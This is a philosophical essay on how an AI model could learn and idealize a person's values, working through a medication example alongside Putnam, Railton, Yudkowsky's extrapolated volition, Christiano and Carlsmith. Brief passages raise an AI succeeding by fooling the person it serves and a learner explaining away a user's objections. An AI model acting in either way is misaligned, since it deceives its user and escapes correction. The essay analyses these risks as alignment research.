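We can try a simplified version on vital heat by comparing only the chance of balance under each option. Maya puts that chance at 0.5 for all three options. The chance for energy is also 0.5 with the antibiotic and with rest, and its divergence from hers with the fever reducer is 0.28 bits. For warmth, the three divergences add up to 1.18 bits. Energy is the better match, so the assistant gives the fever reducer.

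But a coin toss in the next room has a divergence of 0, which makes it a better match than either candidate. De Blanc's full measure would count against the coin because it also compares what the agent senses, and Maya's model connects vital heat with warmth and energy. It is less clear that the full measure could reliably choose between the two original candidates. A person's predictions about something show less about what she means by it when she knows little about it. Maya's three figures of 0.5 may only mean that she has no idea what the treatments do to vital heat, but the method uses them as a description of what vital heat is.

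### Returning an error

The search for the smallest mismatch always produces some map. For the nonexistent sister, it would presumably return the woman who resembled her most. Wentworth expects that a general method for finding correspondences between models is possible, but he thinks it should return an error rather than a wrong answer when nothing corresponds, as with ghosts. Demski also wants an AI to fail gracefully in such cases instead of sticking with the best of several bad translations. He would like this to follow from the definition of the target, without an extra rule.

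The simplest way to make de Blanc's method return errors would be to add a rule that rejects any map whose mismatch is too large. With a limit of 0.2 bits, the assistant would get an error for vital heat, but with a limit of 0.3, it would give Maya's father the fever reducer. Somebody would have to choose the limit, and nothing about Maya or her father favours either figure.

Wentworth concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle such an error. If an assistant dropped vital heat, it would delete a third of the points Maya can win, and she might never find out. If it dropped every value that Demski's believer had explained by appeal to her ancestors, it would drop her objection to murder.

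The error seems more useful as a warning about only the decisions it affects. The assistant can still refuse to give the antibiotic, because rest is better than the antibiotic on every interpretation of vital heat. Only the decision about the fever reducer gives the assistant a reason to hesitate and ask Maya.

### Letting the world and the experts decide

Many words refer to the right thing even when their users are badly mistaken about it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical structure, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" on Earth still referred to H₂O because that was the liquid people there had been drinking and naming, so what they had in their heads did not determine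 what the word referred to.

This explains why the assistant can correct Maya's beliefs about the infection and still be talking about the same thing she is. She uses "the infection" to mean whatever is making her father ill, and that is a virus, even though she expects an antibiotic to clear it.

The people whom healers described as full of vital heat had no single underlying thing in common, so the term doesn't work like "water". Putnam discussed similar cases. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and some diseases turned out to be only clusters of symptoms, while others, such as tuberculosis, had one underlying cause. A jeweller can call both minerals jade without much trouble, but the assistant has to weigh energy against warmth, because the fever reducer makes energy more likely and warmth less likely. It could put half of the 5 points on each, and rest would then win by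 7.5 to 5.75, but nothing about the term "vital heat" supports an equal split over any other.

Putnam also pointed out that people rely on experts. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he said he still meant different trees by the two words because other people could tell them apart. Maya can rely on doctors in this way when she talks about infections. Doctors would tell her that vital heat doesn't exist, while a traditional healer might give her a detailed account of it, so the result depends on whose authority she accepts.

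Demski suggests that an AI should serve people's values using models that, according to those people's own beliefs, track the things they care about well. For example, if a psychiatrist had just won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, you might trust her judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you couldn't follow the theory. The AI's estimates have to track the truth as the person it serves conceives of it, because if they only had to agree with that person's own estimates, the AI could succeed by fooling the person.

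The proposal works well for depression, because most people accept that someone could understand it better than they do. It works less well for vital heat. If Maya trusts only the healer, the assistant follows a theory it knows to be false. If she trusts doctors enough to accept that vital heat doesn't exist, the assistant still doesn't know what to do with her 5 points.

### Replacing the concept

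The assistant might instead offer Maya a better concept. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, called this "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he said the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, more exact, more useful for stating general laws, and as simple as possible. Zoologists did this when they adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales, and physicists did it when they replaced degrees of warmth with temperature.

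P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that an explication can change the subject. If someone is puzzled by an everyday idea, a precise scientific substitute may not address what puzzled him. Strawson compared offering such a substitute to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Herman Cappelen replied to this kind of worry in *Fixing Language* (2018). He argued that people who use a word with somewhat different meanings can still be talking about the same topic. For example, astronomers who stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006 were still talking about planets. The reply is convincing for small changes in meaning, but it gives no rule for how large a change can be before the topic is lost.

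The concept's purpose also matters. In *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”*, McPherson and Plunkett (2023) consider whether to keep, reform or abandon a term, judging mainly by how well it serves inquiry. They think chemists were right to abandon "phlogiston" and psychologists "hysteria" by that standard. Doctors have an equally good case for abandoning "vital heat". But Maya uses the idea to keep track of something she wants for her father, not to do research, and hardly anyone can have used "phlogiston" that way. The failure of vital heat as physiology is therefore no reason to set its value to zero.

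For value transfer, a replacement concept should match the old one in what Maya would want. The assistant can look for cases where the two would lead to different judgements. If her father were burning hot and delirious, the warmth mapping would award her the full 5 points. If Maya would say that his vital heat was badly disturbed, then warmth is not the concept she cares about. Energy would fail in the same way if she thought that a lively man with icy hands was in danger. Both replacements might fail. This test can reveal a bad replacement, but it can't guarantee that a good one exists, and it has to rely on Maya's own judgements.

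### When two models must share a concept

For some concepts the assistant needs none of these rules, because any model that makes the right predictions has to contain those concepts. This is why natural latents matter. A natural latent is a variable that meets the two conditions in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem: it accounts for the whole connection between the observables, and each observable alone is enough to work it out.

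An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose Maya explains two thermometer readings, one from under her father's tongue and one from under his arm, by his body temperature. The AI makes the same predictions about the readings but explains them with some other variable. If that variable accounts for the whole connection between the readings, it must contain all the information they share. That information includes the temperature, because Maya can work it out from either reading. The AI's variable must therefore contain the temperature.

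The converse holds because the AI might have used an odd variable to explain the connection, such as the first reading itself or the second. Maya's variable must be a function of each of these to guarantee a translation into every possible model, and that is true only if she could work it out from either reading alone. If the AI's variable is natural as well, each variable is a function of the other, so they are the same variable under different names.

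Wentworth and Lorell give an example of how little is lost when a concept meets the conditions only roughly. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another thousand flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Knowing one batch leaves on average about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

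When a variable passes this test, it refers to the same thing whichever target is chosen. Correcting Maya's beliefs about antibiotics doesn't change her predictions about the two thermometer readings, so "temperature" means the same thing in her actual and fact-corrected models. It will also have a counterpart in her reflective model, as long as that model makes the same predictions and explains why the two readings agree. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could similarly use the conditions to check whether a concept is likely to survive into theories nobody has thought of yet. The targets may still differ on how likely a temperature is or how much it matters.

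Vital heat fails the test because Maya would have to be able to tell whether it was in balance from her father's energy alone, and also from his warmth alone, which is possible only if the two signs always agree. With the fever reducer, he has energy with probability 0.8 and is warm with probability 0.3, so the signs disagree at least half the time. While he rests, they disagree at least 40% of the time. Among the people Maya nursed before, the signs may have agreed so often that vital heat came close to being a natural latent, since a concept can pass the test in the circumstances where a person learned it but fail once somebody intervenes.

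A further weakness concerns the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two observers of a channel carrying a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the message, but the natural latent is the whole message for the first observer and empty for the second.

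These observers do seem to disagree about how the world works, so it is no surprise that they have different concepts. But this means that a small score on a standard measure of disagreement doesn't show that two agents share their concepts. The post also gives a way of constructing the latent variables that limits how much they can differ. The limit gets looser as the number of observables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

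It is also unclear how many of the concepts in people's values are natural. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as a low-level tool, and says that even everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need more complicated structures built from several natural latents. *Condensation and Relevance* discusses condensation, a related theory that aims to show that agents who agree about some observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share many abstract concepts under further assumptions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. Its own test cases include monogamy and consciousness. Until someone works through cases like these, the theory offers more reassurance about concepts like trees, which worried people least, than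 about concepts like friendship.

### What her model leaves out

The opposite mismatch occurs when the finer model contains something important that Maya's model lacks. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply and spread, so each unnecessary course makes the drugs slightly more likely to fail someone later. Maya has never heard of antibiotic resistance, and her utility function has no term for it.

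An abstraction map sends two detailed states of the world to the same state of Maya's model if they differ only in how many resistant bacteria there are, so both get the same utility. An AI that used the map would therefore act as if Maya were indifferent to resistance, although she has never considered it. Replacing her false probabilities with true ones doesn't help, because the fact-corrected model has the same variables.

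As with an unfamiliar side effect, the assistant can work out part of the missing value from what she already cares about. If a course of antibiotics adds 0.01 to the chance that her father will later have an infection that no drug can clear, and preventing that infection is worth 10 points to her, then the course is worth another 0.1 points less to her.

Most of the harm, however, falls on strangers, and Maya's past choices don't show how much she cares about them. Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that a person may value the happiness of people she will never meet, but her choices can't show how much if they don't affect those people. As far as Maya knew, nothing she gave her father could affect a stranger's infection, so she would have made the same choices whether she cared about strangers a great deal or not at all.

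This doesn't matter for her father's virus, because the antibiotic already scores 2 points below rest. It would matter for an illness that antibiotics treat, like the earlier one in which the drug scored only 1 point above rest. The advice would reverse if Maya counted the harm from resistance as more than 1 point.

De Blanc suggests at the end of his paper that a programmer could give utilities for only some of the states in a model and have the agent generalise to the others. This might help. If Maya keeps her father at home so that the neighbours don't catch his fever, the assistant has some evidence that she cares about not infecting other people, and it could extend this to resistance. But the neighbours are a few people she knows who might fall ill this week, while resistance adds a very small risk for a very large number of strangers over many years. Plenty of people who would protect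 their neighbours give that sort of risk little thought.

The assistant could also explain to Maya what resistance is and see what she makes of it. She might then form a new view about what she owes to strangers. That view would belong to her reflective model, because correcting her existing beliefs could not have produced it.

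## Idealizing values through full information and reflection

Correcting Maya's factual beliefs leaves open some questions about her values. Her dislike of giving antibiotics may come only from an encounter with a rude pharmacist, "vital heat" has no settled meaning, and she has never considered what she owes to strangers who might catch resistant bacteria. One proposal is for an AI to answer such questions as she would if she knew more and thought them over.

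### Eight people who may be wrong about what they want

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described eight people whose present wants or opinions seem open to correction.

| Person | What the person wants or thinks now | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | He wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learning that Doggo is a simple robot with no feelings |
| Betty | She feels passionately about a cause | Learning that she only wants to impress a friend |
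| Cindy | She tries to raise people's average well-being | Hearing the arguments against that aim |
| Denny | He wants a grand piano more than to give $10,000 to a charity that would save several lives | Imagining those lives vividly |
| Ernesto | He can't bear to cut off his hand, which a boulder has trapped | Considering calmly that he will otherwise die |
| Francene | She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Noticing that she keeps paying to trade in a circle |
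| Giovanni | He thinks you must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, that you may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the cases don't differ | Having to give up one of these opinions |
| Harriet | She wants her co-worker to suffer | Her own wish not to want this |

Only Alfred makes a plain factual mistake. He wants to make a conscious puppy happy, and the chance that a walk in the park will do that for Doggo is zero. Correcting his estimate of that chance is enough, because "a happy puppy" has a clear meaning even though Doggo isn't one. Betty also learns a fact, but it concerns where her feelings came from, and the cause she cares about may still be a good one. She has to decide whether to stop caring about it because her concern came from a wish to impress someone. Denny already knows what his money could do, and Harriet may already know everything about her co-worker.

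Maya's dislike of giving antibiotics is like Betty's passion. Suppose she would disown it if she knew where it came from. If the assistant only changes the −2 to 0, the antibiotic scores 4, the same as rest. The dislike had no good basis, but it was the only thing in her model that counted against a useless drug. If the assistant also subtracts an average of 1 point for the upset stomach and 0.1 points for a later infection that no drug can clear, the antibiotic scores 2.9 and rest scores higher again. Improving someone's values while her picture of the consequences is incomplete can therefore make the advice worse.

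*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends "ideal preference" theories as a promising approach for AI because human values are complex and hard to specify. On these theories, what is valuable depends on what people would want under better conditions. The theories differ on which conditions count as better and on what question the improved person should answer.

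### An informed adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version in *Moral Realism* (1986). To find out what is good for a person, we go through three steps:

1. Take the actual person, A, with her body, history and circumstances.
2. Imagine A+, who is A with complete knowledge of these things and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination.
3. Ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place.

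Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

The third step relies on advice because the two selves may need different things. Lonnie-Plus already knows where the nearest doctor is, so he doesn't need a map of the town, but he might well want Lonnie to look for one.

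Lonnie is mistaken about how to feel better, so an AI that only corrected his factual beliefs would also bring him water. Railton's procedure goes beyond correcting beliefs when A+ would want A to have different ends. For example, Maya-Plus might want Maya to stop caring about vital heat and start caring about resistance.

An assistant would have to change the third step slightly and ask what Maya-Plus would want the assistant, rather than Maya, to do. Maya-Plus might want Maya to follow a simple rule, such as never giving leftover medicine, because Maya can't tell one illness from another. The assistant can tell them apart, so if it followed the same rule, it would be following advice meant for someone who knows less than it does.

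### Coherent extrapolated volition for one person

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A but his "volition" is for box B, and that giving him box A would not really help him.

The full proposal is for an AI to act on what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions, but most of the conditions also make sense for one person. She would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. She would think faster, so she might find a simple way to reach a banana instead of an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. She would also have grown up further in the company of others, since that is how people's values normally develop.

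She would also be more the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalization and that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will strengthen over the years, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his earlier decision. Yudkowsky would therefore not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. The same reasoning would exclude Harriet's cruel desire from her volition.

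The last condition is that the AI should extrapolate a person in the way she would want. The AI checks whether she wants a desire to count before working out what follows from it. Maya could exclude her grudge against the pharmacist at this point.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much the person contradicts herself, like someone who would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

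He wants the AI to act more readily on a distant self's warnings than on its positive wishes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

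Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for people who help each other. A friend should not extrapolate past the point where you would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in others' lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, since carrying out a dangerous wish despite its own objections could amount to murder. But he imagines an AI that might have a complete readout of Fred's brain. Maya's assistant has only her choices and conversation to go on, so the rule for friends seems to suit it better.

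### Deferring to the result of a long deliberation

Yudkowsky leaves the process of extrapolation largely unspecified. The general form of a reflective target is easy to write down, as *Indirect decision theory* does for a person's utility U in any possible world w:

U(w) = how good she would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

*Indirect decision theory* uses this definition because her utility function probably has no simple description, and she wouldn't know the description if one existed.

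In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify the process precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. Christiano's construction starts with an exact mathematical model of a person and places it in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power. The modeled person has as much time as she needs and eventually settles on a utility function, which the AI then maximizes. Nobody has to carry out the deliberation, because the AI only has to reason about how it would end, as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write out.

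This gives the assistant a right answer to be unsure about, which it lacked when it had to guess what vital heat meant. Suppose it thinks the deliberating Maya would identify vital heat with energy with probability r, and would otherwise drop it. The fever reducer beats rest by 0.5 points in the first case and loses by 1 in the second, so its expected lead is

0.5r − (1 − r) = 1.5r − 1,

which is positive if r is above two-thirds. At r = 0.7, the assistant would give her father the fever reducer for an expected gain of 0.05 points. Yudkowsky's AI might consider this too much spread to act on.

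Christiano described his construction as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He later acknowledged that an AI might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition, and that a person in such unfamiliar surroundings might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones than people in the real world would.

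*Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore included a version that relies on people living in possible real futures, with an AI protecting them while they think. Each person can delegate to someone slightly further in the future, and the AI uses their answers to judge which future to bring about. Christiano saw a new difficulty, which is that someone late in the chain might realise the process had gone wrong early on but not want to report it, because the AI might then choose a future in which she doesn't exist.

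Another objection is that a long deliberation might fail in ways we can already describe. Its participants might become strange in their ideal environment, or give in to social pressure. If we would reject the result in those cases, the result can't be what we mean by a person's values. One could reply that the participants also know about these dangers and have plenty of time to guard against them. This reply is more reassuring about dangers they consider at the start than about a gradual change that they no longer mind by the time they could notice it.

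### The prior a person would endorse

Demski's proposal to give an AI the person's prior has a similar difficulty, because real people's probabilities are often bad. He answers that the AI should use the prior the person would endorse on reflection, rather than one that researchers extract from her brain or behaviour.

Using the prior Maya would endorse on reflection, rather than the one in her behaviour, can make a large difference. Her behaviour implied she thought it a million times more likely that antibiotics cure 90% of viral infections than that 40% clear with or without treatment. Suppose that, on reflection, she would not endorse odds of more than a hundred to one about a medical question she has never studied. The assistant then reads the records of ten patients who took antibiotics for viral infections, four of whom recovered. This result is about 1,800 times more likely if antibiotics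 do nothing. The assistant would still favour the 90% cure rate by about 550 to one if it started from the prior in her behaviour, but would favour antibiotics having no effect by about 18 to one if it started from the prior she endorses. The endorsed prior could also help if her behaviour showed complete certainty, since she might not endorse being so sure.

Demski would treat ghosts and vital heat the same way. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and he wants the AI to learn how they think they should deal with this, which he distinguishes from how they actually do.

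*Learning Normativity* discusses how an AI could learn such a standard, using language as its main example. Children hear many mistakes, and nobody can give them a complete set of grammatical rules, but nearly all of them learn to tell correct usage from incorrect. What people say and what they judge to be correct are both good evidence of correct usage, but neither defines it. In the same way, people don't fully endorse their own reactions, so an AI that imitated those reactions perfectly would still fall short of the standard.

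The AI would have to learn without any feedback it could trust completely. It might discover that a person's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that she sometimes says "weird" when she means "bad". It would also need to learn how to interpret feedback, and then how to learn that, and so on. *Learning Normativity* proposes to combine all these levels in one learner that accepts criticism of any part of its own reasoning, including the part that handles criticism. Otherwise, somebody would have to specify the top level perfectly.

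This seems to describe how people correct each other more realistically than a single perfect deliberation does. But a learner that can reinterpret every correction might explain away important ones. If Maya objects to the fever reducer, the assistant could decide she is only tired. *Learning Normativity* recognises this danger and says that such a system would have to interpret people's feedback in trustworthy ways from the start.

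### Whether one mind could know and compare every life

Several philosophers doubted that there could be anyone like A+. Richard Brandt held that a rational desire is one that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) that one can represent the same facts in different ways, and that these may lead to different desires.

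Suppose, for example, that Maya would put the harm to strangers from the antibiotic resistance caused by one course of antibiotics at 0.5 points after reading a table of figures, and at 2 points after watching a film about one patient. For the illness in which the antibiotic scored 1 point higher than rest, she would give the drug after the table and withhold it after the film, even though both could be perfectly accurate. Denny's case has the same problem, since vividly imagining the piano might move him as much as vividly imagining the lives.

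In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that some facts about a life can only be learned by living it. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for instance, is not knowing what many other lives are like. Someone who remembered a hundred other lives could not experience this. Sobel doubted that giving her amnesia before each life and restoring all her memories at the end would leave her in a good position to judge between the lives.

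Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that people's responses to a life depend on their personalities. A timid person may be unable to appreciate what a bold person enjoys about danger, however much she learns. To appreciate every life, she would need traits that one person can't combine, or she would have to change so much that it is unclear why her actual self should accept the changed self's verdict.

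Even someone who fully appreciated two lives might not be able to rank them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticizes utility functions because they leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable. A life of scholarship and a life spent raising children, for example, may be valuable in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equal.

One reply is that most decisions don't require anything like this. To advise Maya about a fever, Maya-Plus has to know about fevers and about Maya, but she doesn't need to know what it is like to be a nun.

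This reply works well for Lonnie's dehydration and for most of Maya's choices. It works less well for antibiotic resistance, because somebody has to decide which information is relevant. The film about the patient is relevant only if strangers matter, and the assistant is still trying to find out how much they matter to her.

### Why the informed self should have a say

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why value should be defined by idealized reactions rather than actual ones. We trust a person's reading of a clock more if she is sober and the light is good, because she is then more likely to get the time right. But philosophers who define value by idealized reactions usually deny that there is an independent truth about value for those reactions to get right. Enoch argued that they therefore can't explain the idealization in the same way, and that it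 looks like a device for avoiding embarrassing results.

Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information matters because people care about things as they really are. If someone wants a drink she believes is gin but is really petrol, her desire is hardly a response to the petrol. Once she knows what is in the glass, her reaction shows whether she favours that drink. So there is still a truth to track about what the options are like, even if there is no truth about which option is valuable.

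The reply seems right about information and easily handles the cases of Alfred and Lonnie, but it gives less support to the other conditions. Harriet may understand exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like and still want it, so accuracy doesn't explain why her wish to be kinder should take priority. An AI would need another reason to favor that wish, and Carlsmith doubts that facts about the world alone can provide one.

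Carlsmith also worries about how strange a fully informed self would be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The larger self compares this to happiness and to abstract jazz, but can't explain why it is good and admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and his larger self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

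It is hard to know whether Carlsmith should believe his idealized self. By assumption, he would agree with that self if he went through the same process. But one could also give an ant or a dog full information and turn it into something like a god, and few people would let the result decide whether to put the dog down. The idealized self may not need to be the same person, since Carlsmith allows that a looser psychological connection could be enough. That connection doesn't show which changes along the way were improvements, though.

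Yudkowsky's rule about warnings helps a little. The galaxy-sized self is distant, so an AI following the rule would be reluctant to build the mirror machines on his word. It might still listen to his objection to the puppies, and then build neither. Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* mentions Stuart Armstrong's related hypothesis that every terrible outcome has some describable feature that would make a person reject it. If so, the larger self should be able to explain what is wrong with the puppies, even if he can't explain what is good about the machines. An AI could then require an explanation before acting on a distant self's warning.

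A less extreme ideal may be more useful. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and watch how different choices turn out, with unlimited patience but no more intelligence than he has now. He trusts the ghost more because he can imagine it. He treats all his idealized selves as advisers whose authority he can accept or refuse. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend didn't have to obey that self. If this is right, an accurate prediction of Maya's reflective values is evidence about what to aim at, but she can still reject those values.

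### The order of learning

An ideal Bayesian reaches the same beliefs whichever of two pieces of evidence comes first, because P(h | a, b) = P(h | b, a). But a person's values may depend on the order of their experiences. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics because she loves them, and starts spending time with libertarians. This person might have ended up with different values if they had met someone else first, even if they later read all the same books.

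Suppose Maya spends a month with a medical textbook and a month with a traditional healer. If she reads the textbook first, she drops the idea of vital heat, and the healer's teaching then interests her only as history. In this case, rest scores 4 points and the fever reducer 3. If she goes to the healer first, she learns to judge vital heat by a patient's energy. The textbook then persuades her that vital heat doesn't exist, but she has come to care about energy and still does. In this case, the fever reducer scores 7 and rest 6.5. Both sequences give her the same information and leave her with no false beliefs about physiology.

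Some information may change people's values without giving them a reason to change. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this may see the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would see it as a revelation. Idealizing her values through full information seems to require that she read it, and reading other books first might not protect her.

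The usual hope is that these differences disappear with enough reflection. Christiano's approach lets deliberation continue until one can expect it to have converged. The textbook and the healer take up only two months of a long education, and Maya might later compare the two sequences and decide which one misled her. But nobody has shown that people's values converge. If different starting points led to different rules for comparing the sequences, more reflection might only make each version of her more confident.

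Partial convergence would still be useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can rule that out without knowing what they would disagree about. Both of Maya's sequences rank the antibiotic below rest, so the assistant can withhold it whichever sequence she would have followed.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued convincingly that betting on convergence is safe only for someone whose values are still unsettled. If all good procedures lead to the same values, such a person misses out by refusing to reflect, and if they don't, no result is better than any other and she loses nothing by picking one. But a person with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for, in exchange for the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure. This suggests that an assistant should be readier to extrapolate Maya's views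 on resistance, which she has never considered, than her wish for her father to get well.

Christiano has suggested idealizing in small steps, with the person approving each step before the next. This would avoid a leap to a vastly expanded self and make it easier to stop when something looked wrong. He concedes that it works best for the first few steps, which fix the most obvious problems. Later steps require hard choices about which improvements are best, and those choices depend on values.

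### What each procedure would need

Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* says that a workable proposal needs both an abstract statement of what it means to improve a person's judgement and a concrete method for improving it. To give Maya's assistant one definite target, Railton's adviser would need a list of the relevant information, a way of presenting it, an order in which Maya-Plus learns it, and a way to settle conflicts that remain after full information, such as a tie between energy and comfort. Lonnie's case needs almost none of this, because every reasonable choice leads to the same glass of water.

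Coherent extrapolated volition would need limits, which Yudkowsky calls ad hoc, on spread, muddle and distance. It would also need a rule about which of a person's wishes about herself take priority. Harriet, for example, wishes she were kinder, but someone else might wish he were more ruthless. If the limits are strict, the procedure will often return no target, and the AI will have to do something safe instead.

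Christiano's construction comes closest to giving one definite answer, because it specifies a model of the person and an environment for her. It also needs a point at which her answer becomes final, and Carlsmith finds every such point arbitrary. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years would seem better. Small changes to the environment might also change the answer, so a precise definition can still give us little reason to prefer it to similar ones.

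Demski's endorsed prior would need an account of which of Maya's endorsements count when they conflict. She might endorse trusting doctors when she is rested but trusting the healer when she is frightened. A learner that revises its standards at every level could settle on one of these, but which one may depend on its starting assumptions and on which of her corrections it received first.

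## How the designer's choices enter, and how to detect them

Someone has to design the procedure that idealizes Maya's values, and the design can change the result. Many of the decisions look technical, so designers may build in their own values without noticing. The main decisions are below, each with two settings that a reasonable person could defend.

| What the designer decides | One setting | Another setting | What it changes for Maya |
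|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Only false beliefs | Also values whose origin she would disown | Whether she keeps her dislike of giving antibiotics |
| Which information she gets, and in what order | The medical textbook first | The traditional healer first | Whether she comes to care about her father's energy for its own sake |
| How long she reflects | One month | Until her views stop changing | Whether a new concern for strangers counts at its strongest or after it has settled |
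| How much consistency weighs against intuition | Her judgements must follow from one principle | Firm judgements about particular cases can stand | Whether a tiny risk to each of a million strangers matters as much as a large risk to one neighbour |
| Whether wishes about her wishes outrank the rest | They do | They count like any other wish | Whether her wish to fuss less over her father lowers the weight on his comfort |

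*Constructive Alignment* (2026) leaves some of these decisions unstated in a short formula. It defines reflective endorsement as D(τ; θ_T), how much a person supports a course of events τ when she judges it by θ_T, her preferences at a final time T. Somebody has to choose T, decide how to find out what she thinks then, and say which parts of the events count as open to revision. After a sleepless night, Maya might regret letting her father rest, but a month later be glad of it. An assistant aiming for her endorsement would need to know which date to use.

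### Three ways to justify a procedure

Suppose Maya asks why the procedure gives her the textbook before the healer. The designer could appeal to a standard that doesn't depend on her, to the attitudes she has now, or to the attitudes she would have after idealization. Carlsmith argues that none of these singles out one procedure.

Full information is the most promising independent standard. It prevents practical mistakes like Alfred's about his puppy. Carlsmith also sees some appeal in the thought that someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world, so any remaining questions are up to her. But the remaining questions include the hard one of what to want for its own sake. If Maya can't learn that from facts, she can't learn it from a complete set of facts either, and her values may still conflict. A designer who adds conditions such as empathy or a calm mood then has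 to explain why, for example, people form better values when calm than when agitated.

One suggestion is to borrow the standards that work in subjects where people can check their answers. Scientists favour simple theories, for example, so the procedure would favour simple moral principles. Carlsmith asks why such standards should carry over to values if there is no independent truth about values, as the view he is examining assumes.

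The designer could instead use the procedure that Maya favours now. But she may not favour any one procedure, and Carlsmith compares relying on her preference in that case to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by the best voting rule. Her answer might also depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. Even if her answer were clear, the designer would still need a reason to let her opinions about procedures govern all her other values. Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruel wish, for example, is a desire just as the cruel wish is.

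This approach also does not allow for the possibility that Maya is wrong about the procedure. If she learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop caring about her father, she would probably start to doubt that way of reflecting.

The remaining option is the procedure Maya would favour if she were idealized. This is circular, because the designer has to decide how to idealize her before asking. A designer might accept the circularity and look for a procedure that leaves the person glad to have gone through it. Carlsmith objects that this is too easy to achieve, since anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Maya might similarly come to recommend whichever order she had followed, textbook first or healer first.

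Checking for approval still makes sense, because a procedure that people later regret has failed by its own standard. Regret is therefore much stronger evidence against a procedure than approval is for it.

Carlsmith argues against the idea that some procedure defines what is valuable for a person. His argument doesn't rule out something weaker that may be enough for a designer, such as a procedure whose advice is usually better than Maya's unaided judgement. But he concludes that people partly create their values by choosing which of their hypothetical selves to listen to. If he is right, a designer who chooses the procedure makes some of those choices for Maya, however well the designer understands her.

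### Preference purification in economics

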